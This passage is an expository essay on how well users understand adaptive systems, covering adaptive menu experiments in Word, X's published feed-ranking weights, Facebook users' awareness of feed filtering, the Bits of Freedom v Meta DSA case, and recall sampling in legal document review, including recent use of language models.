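Because laboratory tasks last minutes and people use a word processor for years, McGrenere, Baecker and Booth followed 20 Word 2000 users at their own computers for about six weeks. For four of those weeks, participants had a version with a button to switch between the complete menus and a second set, which started with six commands and to which they added whatever they wanted. The researchers then replaced this version with Word 2000's adaptive menus for two weeks.

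Thirteen of the 20 participants ranked the version they had built themselves above Word 2000, with or without its adaptive menus. On average, participants felt less in control of the software when they went back to Word 2000. In the final interview, the researchers asked whether they could explain how the adaptive menus worked, and seven of the 20 had to be told that the short menus were adapting to them.

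Those seven were worse off than someone with a wrong idea of the rule, because they did not know there was a rule. Six of them were among the ten participants the researchers had classed as "feature-shy", meaning that they disliked having many functions on screen. Only two of those ten preferred the adaptive menus to ordinary full ones, compared with seven of the ten who liked features. McGrenere and colleagues took this as a sign that not knowing about the adaptation made people less satisfied with it. But the group was small, and people who disliked complicated software may simply have disliked the adaptive menus too.

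The study has other weaknesses. Everyone used the versions in the same order, and the personal menus were much sparser than Word's. Gajos and colleagues point out that people may have liked having less on the screen, whether or not anything adapted. Not everyone wanted the work of choosing, either. Six of the seven people who did not rank the personal version first had started building their own menus but gave up, frustrated by the time it took.

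### Copying commands instead of moving them

The 2006 experiments tested a design called a split interface, which copied commands the user was likely to need onto an extra toolbar in Word and left the originals where they were. The researchers compared it with ordinary Word and two other adaptive designs. One moved commands from menus to the main toolbar, which pushed the neighbouring buttons along. The other left everything in place and highlighted likely commands in magenta.

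In the first experiment, 26 people drew flowcharts, sorted quotations and edited posters. They rated the split interface above both ordinary Word and the highlighting. They did not rate the moving version significantly better than ordinary Word, and some people complained of being disoriented when buttons vanished from menus. In theory, the moving version should have helped most, because it brought up only buttons that were hard to reach, while the split interface sometimes copied buttons already on view. The tasks varied too much for the times to show a clear difference.

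The second experiment therefore had eight people simply click one specified button after another. They were significantly faster with copied commands than with ordinary Word. They were also faster with moved commands, but the difference fell just short of significance.

This is probably because a wrong guess does little harm when the software copies a button instead of moving it. Someone who knows where the button is can keep using it there and ignore the new toolbar. When the software moves the button, everyone who had learned its position has to search for it, including people who had no use for the adaptation. Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, call copying elective adaptation and moving mandatory adaptation. They write that the elective design was faster, but in the experiment with eight people, the times for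 copying and moving did not differ significantly. The evidence that copying beats an unchanged interface is stronger than the evidence that it beats moving.

How often menu items move also matters. In a 1994 study by Sears and Shneiderman, people did better with split menus, which moved commands to the top but changed only once per user or session. People did worse with Findlater and McGrenere's adaptive menu, which could change after every selection.

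Copying also has a drawback, since people have to glance at the extra toolbar to see whether it holds what they want. Several participants wanted the copies closer to the originals. Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues later designed a menu that neither moved commands nor added a second place to look. When it opened, it showed the likely commands at once in their usual positions and faded the others in gradually. In two experiments with 48 people in total, this was faster than a static menu when the predictions were accurate, and not significantly slower when they were poor.

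### Accuracy against predictability

When the menus stay fixed, designers can still choose whether an adaptive toolbar uses a simple rule that people understand or a model that guesses better but that people cannot follow. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues tested this choice in their 2008 paper, *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. They expected accuracy to help, but expected predictability to do more for people's satisfaction and their use of the toolbar.

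Twenty-three experienced Office users saw a picture of a button and had to find it in a modified version of Word. They could always use the normal menus, but an extra toolbar at the top right also held eight buttons. The researchers made the toolbar include the target button 50% of the time in some rounds and 70% in others. In the predictable rounds, the toolbar held the eight buttons the person had used most recently. In the unpredictable rounds, its buttons changed at random. Everyone did all four combinations, with 60 buttons to find in each.

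| | Random, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Most recent, 50% accurate | Most recent, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the round, in seconds | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Toolbar used when it held the right button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| Felt in control (out of 7) | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| Knew when the toolbar would help (out of 7) | 1.95 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 4.24 |
| Found it frustrating (out of 7) | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |

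Higher accuracy cut the time for a round by about a tenth and made people use the toolbar more. Predictability had no significant effect on either. These results count against Shneiderman's position, especially the comparison between a random toolbar that was right 70% of the time and an understandable one that was right 50% of the time. People were faster with the random toolbar, used it more, and found it more useful and less frustrating, even though they rated it less predictable.

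But predictability did make people feel more in control, by about as much as accuracy did. The average control rating rose from 3.73 to 4.73 when the toolbar was predictable, and from 3.80 to 4.66 when it was more accurate. Gajos and colleagues concluded that gains in one could not fully make up for losses in the other, because the two affect different parts of satisfaction.

Predictability may also have helped people decide where to look. The researchers tracked the eyes of 16 participants in some extra rounds. When people looked first at the random toolbar, they failed to find the button there 41% of the time, close to the 40% expected by chance. With the predictable toolbar, the failure rate was 34%. The sample was small, and any benefit was too slight to show up in the overall times.

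Many participants did not realise that the random toolbar was random. They often said its behaviour seemed random, yet assumed it had a purpose and was trying to "guess" or "help". Users' belief that a system behaves purposefully is therefore poor evidence that it does.

### How far the toolbar result reaches

The 2008 experiment is good evidence that people don't always need to understand an adaptive program to benefit from it. However, wrong guesses had only minor consequences in that experiment.

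The normal menus stayed in place, so a wrong guess wasted only a glance at the toolbar. Suppose a right guess saves *s* seconds, a wrong one wastes *c* seconds, and the system is right with probability *p*. Relying on it saves time on average if *p* × *s* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently if *p* > *c* / (*s* + *c*). If a copied button saves two seconds and a useless glance wastes one, the toolbar has to be right more than a third of the time. If correctly hiding an email saves five seconds and wrongly hiding one loses an hour, the filter has to be right more than 99.8% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why a toolbar that is right 70% of the time can be welcome, while an inbox filter with the same accuracy would be useless. The same problem arises when language models write a new layout for each request and there is no fixed menu to fall back on.

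People could also see every wrong guess immediately, because they had a picture of the button they needed. When asked how accurate the toolbar had been, they gave average estimates of 50.0% for the less accurate version and 69.0% for the more accurate one. These estimates were almost exactly right, and people relied more on the more accurate version. The experiment can't show that people will adjust their reliance as sensibly when they can't see the system's misses, as in the invented inbox.

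Finally, "unpredictable" meant random. The researchers chose this as a worst case for a complex algorithm that users could not understand. A real model has regularities that people may partly learn, so it might leave them feeling more in control than the random toolbar did. But it could be worse in another way, because random errors are not concentrated on one kind of item, while a learned model may fail repeatedly on the same kind, such as messages from people who write once a year.

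The researchers also set the accuracy themselves, whereas a designer has to find out whether a model guesses better than the most-recently-used rule, and by how much. The experiment shows that a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy mattered more for speed than predictability did. It does not show whether a five-point gain would, and the researchers left the question of how large a gain is needed to future work.

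### Commands that people never learn about

All these experiments timed people who knew which command they wanted. People also use menus to discover what a program can do, and hidden commands are harder to notice.

In 2008, Findlater and McGrenere had 36 people use adaptive split menus on large and small screens. They measured speed and tested whether people recognised commands they had not needed during the task. Findlater and Gajos report that the more accurate menus were faster but left people less aware of the unused commands. That is presumably because people had to search the rest of the menu less often. The more accurate menus helped most on the small screen, where finding a command took more effort.

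A follow-up study found that people who had worked with highly accurate menus did worse when they were later given new tasks. In her 2009 thesis, *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces*, Findlater traces the idea to interviews with long-term users of a program they could customise themselves. Users can therefore have the same problem with menus they arranged themselves, though they at least know that they removed something.

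In the 2008 toolbar experiment, raising accuracy improved speed, use and satisfaction. But accuracy also does harm, because people whose menu nearly always offers the right command have little reason to read the other commands. No wrong guess alerts them to what they are overlooking, and a count of correct predictions would not reveal it.

Findlater and Gajos think that awareness matters more in complicated software that people are supposed to master, and that speed matters more in programs they use occasionally. They suggest that a menu could also offer commands that a user has not tried but might find useful. Such a menu would probably score lower on the accuracy measure used in these experiments, because people would ignore many of its suggestions.

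## Social feeds ranked by prediction

Unlike people in the menu experiments, who were looking for commands they knew existed, people who open a social feed usually don't know what their friends have posted, so they have nothing to compare the screen with.

The simplest rule for a feed is to show posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. Most large platforms instead rank posts by a model's estimate of how likely the user is to react to them, and many of the posts come from accounts the user doesn't follow.

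### How X scores a post

X, formerly Twitter, published the formula behind its main feed in 2023. On 13 August 2026 it added the weights it was actually using, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. In the notes that accompany its code, X (2026) describes the process, which has four main steps:

1. The software collects candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others are strangers' posts that a model picks out as similar to what the user has engaged with before. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, blocked accounts and muted words.
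2. A second model reads the user's history of likes, replies and shares. For each candidate it estimates the probability of each of many reactions, such as a like, a reply, a block or a report.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Reactions that suggest dislike have negative weights.
4. It then adjusts the scores, for example by lowering those of strangers' posts, and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

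According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, makes about sixty predictions for each, keeps 50 and shows 35. It gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and a report −234.

The example below uses only these four weights, with invented probabilities. The user follows a cycling club, which does not follow them back.

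| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | Report | Weighted sum | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, 10:00: "Cyclists should pay road tax" | 4% | 10% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.603 | 0.452 |
| Club, 09:00: photos from last Sunday | 30% | 2% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Club, 12:00: this Sunday's ride is cancelled | 2% | 1% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.100 | 0.063 |

For the stranger's post, the sum is 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0005 = 0.603. X multiplies strangers' scores by 0.75, which leaves 0.452. It also multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, so the cancellation post's score falls from 0.100 to 0.063.

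A newest-first feed would show the cancellation at the top, then the photos, and would leave out the stranger's post. The ranked feed puts the cancellation last. The model can produce this order without making a mistake, because it ranks posts by how likely people are to react to them, and people rarely like or reply to a notice, even one they need.

The stranger's post comes first mainly because the model predicts a reply. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports research suggesting that X drives engagement by getting users to fight in the replies.

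X says in its notes that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. That describes how the model judges a post, but people still set the weights and multipliers, and there are many more of these than the example needs. If two people follow each other, the weight on a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. Replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same 0.75 multiplier as strangers' posts. One post from a little-known author can move up to about fifteenth place, and the software that inserts ads can reorder posts again after the ranking.

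### What Facebook users believed

Users can take ranking into account only if they know about it. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users from around Champaign, Illinois, recruited to roughly match the US population in age, gender, race and income. One question was whether a public post by an imaginary friend would appear in the participant's News Feed. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that Facebook left any posts out. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

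The researchers then showed participants two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and one with what Facebook had shown them. Seven of the unaware participants had assumed that certain friends didn't post. A few thought a friend had left Facebook, and some had concluded that a friend was hiding posts from them because the two weren't close. As with the lease in the invented inbox, participants drew false conclusions from what was missing, but here the conclusions were about people they knew.

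Long use of Facebook did not correct the mistake. Aware and unaware participants did not differ noticeably in how many years they had been members, how many friends they had, or what share of their friends' posts Facebook showed them. But the aware group visited about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the unaware group. People mostly discovered the ranking when they had something to compare the feed with. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group were aware, and they mentioned that Facebook showed them how many people each of their posts had reached. Twelve of the 15 aware participants had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others.

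Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or angry when they saw the posts Facebook had hidden. When allowed to rearrange the results, participants moved 43% of their friends between "rarely", "sometimes" and "mostly" shown, but moved only 17% of a sample of individual posts between shown and hidden. More than half came to appreciate the filtering during the session, since much of the hidden material was friends' chatter with one another. So the ranking was usually acceptable for individual posts, but it often did not reflect which people mattered to the user.

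Two to six months later, 30 participants answered a follow-up email, and 83% of them reported changing how they used Facebook. Thirteen had started using its feed settings, mostly to sort by "Most Recent". Ten had changed how they interacted with friends to influence what they saw, for instance by liking a friend's posts to keep that friend in their feed. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and the other six were less satisfied. One participant felt less snubbed when her posts got no response, because she now knew many friends had never seen them.

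Researchers call users' own explanations of an algorithm folk theories. One participant in a study by Eslami and colleagues believed that a picture posted without a comment would reach fewer friends. Eslami and colleagues also cite teenagers who put product names in their posts because they thought Facebook favoured commercial words. Some folk theories may be right, but a user who tests one sees only the next feed, which would have been different anyway, so the user can't tell whether the theory explains the change.

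The study was small, covered one area and relied on people's own reports of what they had changed. It is also more than ten years old, and many more people probably now know that feeds are ranked. Knowing this is enough to stop someone blaming a friend for silence, but they still won't know which friends the feed has left out.

### Turning the ranking off and on

Two large experiments tested what happens when people move between ranked and chronological feeds. In one, run during the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranking to newest first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users became less active and spent substantially less time on the platforms.

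Guess and colleagues found that showing posts in date order reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram. A user who chooses newest first to escape manipulation may therefore see more unreliable material. Sorting by date does not factor in how reliable a source is, and it gives more space to accounts that post more often.

Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right?* reports that the change had no measurable effect on people's political attitudes, and contrasts this result with a newer experiment on X. In that experiment, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023.

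Users who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more engaged and moved towards more conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their feelings towards the opposing party did not change.

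Switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the ranking had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and that they kept seeing posts from those accounts after the switch.

Both experiments found that turning the ranking off had little effect on political attitudes. Only the X experiment also tested turning it on, so the two conflict less than they seem to. But they covered different platforms and years, and the X result may not hold for Facebook.

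The follow list is the part of the X result that matters most for legibility. "Newest first from accounts I follow" is a transparent rule, but the ranked feed influenced which accounts the user follows. The user can still read the list and remove accounts from it, which nobody can do with a model's estimate of their interests.

Platforms could also rank posts by something other than the chance of a reaction. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, without X's involvement. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and changed where those posts appeared. This altered how participants felt about their political opponents. The new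 order was no easier for users to predict than X's own, but outside researchers had chosen its aim and stated it openly.

### What a list of parameters tells a user

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, covers ranked feeds in two articles. Article 27 applies to online platforms generally. Their terms and conditions must explain in plain language the main parameters of any system that ranks or recommends content, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to choose between them directly and easily in the part of the service where they see that content.

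Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that is not based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests. The option need not be chronological. A platform could show everyone the same posts, ordered by a secret popularity score. This would involve no profiling, but users still couldn't work out how the posts were ordered.

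Article 27 does not require numerical weights, so X has disclosed far more than a list of main parameters. But a user who knows every weight still cannot predict the order in the cycling example. If the model put the chance of a report on the stranger's post at 0.15% instead of 0.05%, the post's adjusted score would drop to 0.277, below the score of the club's photos. The user never sees either percentage and cannot estimate such a small difference.

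Publishing the full formula also led to a new folk theory that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight on a report is 468 times the size of the weight on a like (234 versus 0.5). According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code now includes a long comment explaining why this is wrong. The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports or likes it has already received. Reports need a large weight because they are rare.

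What users do learn about the ranking soon goes out of date. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* reports that in the 2023 formula a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, so a reply had 54 times the weight of a like. By August 2026, it had ten times the weight. Mick's early December 2026 thread, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, lists four changes since August to the weight for "not interested", which went from −43.2 to −55.72.

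X now labels posts that push people to reply, and its notes say that predicted replies to such posts do not count towards their ranking. Mick, who reads every release of the code, could not confirm this because the last switch that controls it is not in the public code. Mick thinks the switch is probably on.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, anticipated much of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written after the 2023 release. Twitter had withheld its trained models and the data behind them for privacy reasons, so nobody outside the company could find out why it had recommended a particular tweet to a particular user. In May 2026, X added a small trained model that anyone can run. Outsiders can use it to see how the stages fit together, but not to reproduce any one person's feed.

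Narayanan still thought the formula was worth publishing. For example, it showed that the predicted chance of negative feedback had a high weight, so users could improve their feeds by spending some time marking what they didn't want. Weights can also show researchers what a company is aiming for, as X's large weight on replies does. For an individual user, the weights are more like general advice than a way to check their own feed.

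People who post may gain more from a tool that X announced alongside the August code. According to PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat*, the tool is supposed to show users whether X's systems have limited the visibility of their account or posts, which they cannot learn from a list of parameters.

### Bits of Freedom v Meta

In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta over how hard it was to find the feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram, and how long that choice lasted. The apps switched users back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom asked for an urgent ruling because the Netherlands was holding parliamentary elections on 29 October.

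On 2 October, the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had broken the DSA (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). The judge rejected the idea that users deliberately undo their choice when they move between sections of an app. The court also objected that having to choose "again and again" leads to "choice fatigue" (quoted in Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). It ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice until the user changed it, and to make the option directly and easily accessible in several places where it had not been.

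The automatic reset could also cause mode confusion because, as in the cockpits, the system changed mode without a command to do so. Someone who chose the chronological feed, left to read their messages and came back might not have noticed that the feed was ranked again. If they saw no posts from a friend, they would then have concluded that the friend had not posted, which would have been a sound inference in the chronological feed.

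The court had given Meta two weeks to make the changes, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta replied that they would take six to twelve months, and the appeal court suspended the orders until 31 December. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, except for about 4% of users, who waited until mid-March while the company dealt with technical faults.

On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). The judgment mostly concerns urgency and penalties, because Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it broke the DSA. Meta still disagrees with that finding and said it would contest it in separate, full proceedings. The court rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that a small downward arrow beside "For You" on Instagram did not make the other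 feed easy enough to find, because it thought users would recognise the arrow as a menu.

Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders cover only the Netherlands, and Fabbri notes that a win for Meta could return Dutch users to the version that the rest of the EU has. The European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against very large platforms, has not issued its own interpretation of Article 27(3).

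In August 2026, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* reported that Meta appeared to be following all the court's orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time. Checking this took months of repeated tests, with help from users, lawyers and technical experts. Meta introduced the changes in phases and often shows different versions of a screen to different groups, so testers who saw an unexpected screen could not tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach of the orders. They could see whether their own feeds were in date order, but it was much harder to check that Meta had given everyone that option.

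### What date order restores

A lasting chronological option lets users do with a feed what date order lets them do with an inbox, including draw conclusions from what is missing. If they scroll back to yesterday and find nothing from a friend, the friend has probably not posted since then, provided the platform shows all of their posts.

This takes time, and somebody who follows 900 accounts may never get back to yesterday's posts. The results from Facebook and Instagram also give people a reason to keep the ranking on, because it showed them less untrustworthy content. After the study, a few of Eslami's participants switched between the two feeds to see both what was popular and what was new. Used this way, the chronological feed can show people what the ranked feed leaves out. Most of the unaware participants had lacked this second view. It only works if users can switch easily and always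 know which feed they are seeing.

It is unclear whether many people would do this. The drop in time spent on chronological feeds could mean that people enjoyed them less, or that they found what they wanted and left. Fabbri also raises the question, and notes that in August 2025 the Commission was still seeking outside experts to help it learn how often people use such controls.

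## Searching for every relevant document in lawsuits and medical reviews

Someone who misses a friend's post in a ranked feed usually loses little. In a lawsuit or a review of medical research, one missing document can change the outcome, so people in both fields have tried to measure how much their searches miss.

In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The side that holds the documents searches its own files and decides what to hand over. Lawyers have often done this by keyword. They can see how a keyword rule works, but that isn't enough for them to know roughly how much they are missing.

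### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested full-text search on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, assembled for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. They used IBM's STAIRS software, which could find any word or combination of words. Two of the defence lawyers made 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for more searches as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had set that figure as the minimum they needed to defend the case.

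Blair and Maron could calculate precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, from the lawyers' verdicts. Recall, the share of relevant documents that are retrieved, was harder to measure because it also depends on documents the search missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole would have needed to be very large. Blair and Maron instead took random samples from the parts of the unretrieved collection where they expected to find relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing they were not ordinary search results, and their verdicts were used to estimate how many relevant documents those parts contained. Blair and Maron did not count relevant documents in the other unretrieved parts, so their recall figures are upper limits.

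Across the 40 requests for which both measures were calculated, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. Only one search passed 75% recall, and the worst found 2.8% of the relevant documents.

Most of the failures happened because people used different words for the same thing. To find documents about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with several names. Critics of what had happened did call it an accident, but those who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here". Another search used the phrase "trap correction". The researchers later found the same thing under "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and, in a city that had tested it, "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours tracing these alternative names and stopped because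 they ran out of time.

Requiring more words in a search makes it miss more relevant documents. Suppose a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a word, and 70% of the relevant documents contain it. For a second word, the figures are 50% and 60%. If all four are independent, the chance that a search requiring both words finds a given relevant document is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13%. With five required words and 70% for every figure, the chance is under 3%. The lawyers' searches often required four or five words because a single common word could bring up more than 10,000 documents.

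The results astonished the lawyers. They had seen only the documents the searches found, and about four fifths of those were relevant. They could not have listed the missing documents from memory, although they recognised relevant ones very consistently when they saw them. When the lawyers ran the searches themselves in a small test with five of the requests, their recall was not significantly better than the paralegals'.

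The lawyers could have said whether a search would find any single document and why, so the rule was predictable and auditable in that sense. But they couldn't predict how it would perform on the whole collection without knowing what words the documents used, and they saw no sign of the documents that used different words. The study covers one lawsuit and one program, and it did not test a learned model on the same requests. It is evidence that expert users can miss most of the relevant documents even when the search rule is transparent, but it leaves open whether they would have missed fewer with a model.

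### Technology-assisted review

Lawyers can also train a model to recognise relevant documents, a method called technology-assisted review or predictive coding. It usually works like this:

1. Lawyers who know the case read some documents and label each one relevant or not relevant.
2. The software looks for features that distinguish the two groups and gives every other document a score.
3. The lawyers label more documents, including some the software has picked out, and the software updates its scores.
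4. When the scores have settled, the lawyers choose a cutoff. They hand over or read the documents above it and discard the rest.
5. They read a random sample of the discarded pile to estimate how many relevant documents it contains.

In a later variant, continuous active learning, reviewers keep labelling documents throughout the review. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that starts from a short query or one relevant document and continues until the reviewers have read substantially all the relevant ones.

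The same two researchers, Grossman and Cormack, had earlier compared such methods with people reading everything. Their 2011 paper, *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used results from a 2009 search competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Teams received 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron, along with mock demands for documents. Law students and professional reviewers read samples of the same collection. If a team disputed a reader's verdict on a document, a senior lawyer made the final decision.

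On five demands, the teams' recall averaged 76.7%, compared with an estimated 59.3% for the human readers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The teams' precision averaged 84.7%, compared with 31.7% for the readers, a statistically significant difference. On average, the teams had read only 1.9% of the documents.

The readers' recall varied from 25% to 80%. Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected, and judged that 65% were plain mistakes and only 4% were debatable. In one of the plain mistakes, the demand was about destroying documents, and reviewers rejected an email whose sender wrote of "shredding 'till 11am".

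The comparison favours technology-assisted review in some ways. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the eleven teams because these seemed most likely to beat human readers, and Cormack had worked on one of them, the University of Waterloo's. But the human readers had more detailed instructions than the teams, and their samples had an unusually high share of relevant documents, which probably made the readers less likely to overlook one.

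Only Waterloo used a learned model to rank documents. The other team, from a company called H5, wrote many narrow, deterministic queries, partly using software. Each query matched a few documents, and the team repeatedly measured the results on samples and corrected the queries. On the one demand it handled, H5 reached 76.2% recall, close to Waterloo's average. The paralegals in the 1985 study had also used deterministic queries, but nobody measured what those queries missed until after the lawyers were satisfied. H5's result suggests that measuring and correcting a search can matter more than whether it uses rules or a model.

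### The first court approval

In February 2012, a US court approved technology-assisted review, apparently for the first time, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (Peck, 2012). Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. The magistrate judge had argued for the technology in a magazine article a few months earlier. Both sides accepted the technology in principle but disagreed about how MSL should use it.

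MSL's senior lawyers would label a random sample of 2,399 emails and others they found by keyword or judgment. They would then do seven rounds of corrections, reading at least 500 documents in each, and finish by reading a random sample of 2,399 discarded documents. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every document it read in this process that wasn't legally privileged, including those it had marked irrelevant.

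Peck wrote that he might be "less interested in the science behind the 'black box'" than in its recall and precision. He also criticized the alternatives. A keyword search for "training" alone had returned 165,208 hits. He compared the usual way of choosing keywords to the children's game Go Fish, because lawyers have to guess which words are in the other side's files.

The plaintiffs objected that nobody had set in advance how many relevant documents the final sample could contain before the method counted as a failure. Peck replied that one highly relevant document might mean retraining the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter. He had already refused to let MSL stop at the top 40,000 documents when nobody knew what that would leave out. *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports that a district judge upheld his orders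 that April.

### What a sample of 299 can show

Suppose a model has discarded 100,000 documents and 1% of them, or 1,000, are relevant. A document drawn at random has a 99% chance of being irrelevant. The chance that 299 random draws all turn out irrelevant is 0.99 multiplied by itself 299 times, which is just under 0.05. The sample therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one relevant document:

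1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95

If the lawyers read the 299 documents and find nothing relevant, they can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the pile is relevant. But the pile could still contain hundreds of relevant documents, and a sample of this size will often include none of them.

| Relevant share of the pile | Relevant documents among 100,000 | Chance that a sample of 299 contains one or more |
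|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,000 | 99.99% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 95% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3% |

To lower the limit from 1% to 0.1%, the lawyers would have to read about 3,000 documents and find no relevant ones. The size of the pile hardly affects how many they must read, so 299 documents are also enough to test for 1% in a pile of ten million, even though 1% of that pile is 100,000 documents.

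Lawyers can't calculate recall from the elusion rate alone, which is the share of the discarded pile that is relevant. If they have found 4,000 relevant documents and the pile holds 1,000 more, recall is 80%. If they have found only 250 and the pile is the same, recall is 20%, as low as the average in the 1985 study.

This arithmetic requires only a random sample and someone who can recognise a relevant document. The same test works whether a keyword list, a neural network or a paralegal did the search, and an explanation of how the model reached its scores would not change the result.

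However, reviewers can't tell from the test why the model missed a document, or whether it will miss the same kind again. Even if the sample contains no relevant documents, the model may have discarded a small group of related ones. If it has discarded all ten emails in which a manager admits the fault, a sample of 299 will probably contain none of them.

### Generative AI as the reviewer

Since then, some lawyers have begun using large language models, which can judge documents from written instructions without labelled examples. According to a DLA Piper analysis (2026) that Peck co-wrote after leaving the bench, the first federal ruling to accept such a model's final decisions about documents came in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California.

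ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* describes an order signed on 30 June 2026. LinkedIn planned to filter its files with 25 search strings and let the model decide which of the remaining 204,444 documents were relevant. People would check only samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from filtering by keyword first, and to make it disclose its elusion estimates, error rates and number of human reviewers. They did not oppose letting the model decide relevance.

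The court refused both requests. The parties had negotiated their agreement before lawyers were thinking about reviews of this kind, and it required LinkedIn only to say that it was using technology-assisted review. To get more, the plaintiffs had to identify a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced, and the number of documents did not count as a deficiency. ComplexDiscovery points out that this creates a difficulty, because only the side that holds the documents can measure how many relevant ones it discarded.

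The keyword filter adds to the difficulty. Suppose the search strings keep 60% of the relevant documents and the model then finds 90% of those. Overall recall is 54%, but by sampling only what the model rejected, the lawyers could estimate only the 90%. The keywords, which are the transparent part of the process, would cause most of the misses, and nobody would see those misses without also sampling the documents the keywords removed. The plaintiffs raised this problem. The court said their concern might have been justified if they had shown that the strings were too narrow, and it told the two sides to discuss the strings.

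A week later, another judge in the same district entered an agreement in *James v. Cerebras* that included nearly the same disclosures the LinkedIn plaintiffs had failed to get. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the parties agreed to logs of how they changed their prompts, a sample of the discarded documents at 95% confidence and a maximum elusion rate (the share of discarded documents that are relevant) of 3%. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) adds that if one side filters by keyword before using AI, the other can sample the excluded documents.

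A 3% limit still allows 3,000 missed documents in a discarded pile of 100,000, which could be a tenth of all the relevant documents or most of them. In a 2024 case against OpenAI that Sidley summarises, the parties disagreed about whether to judge a search by recall or by elusion.

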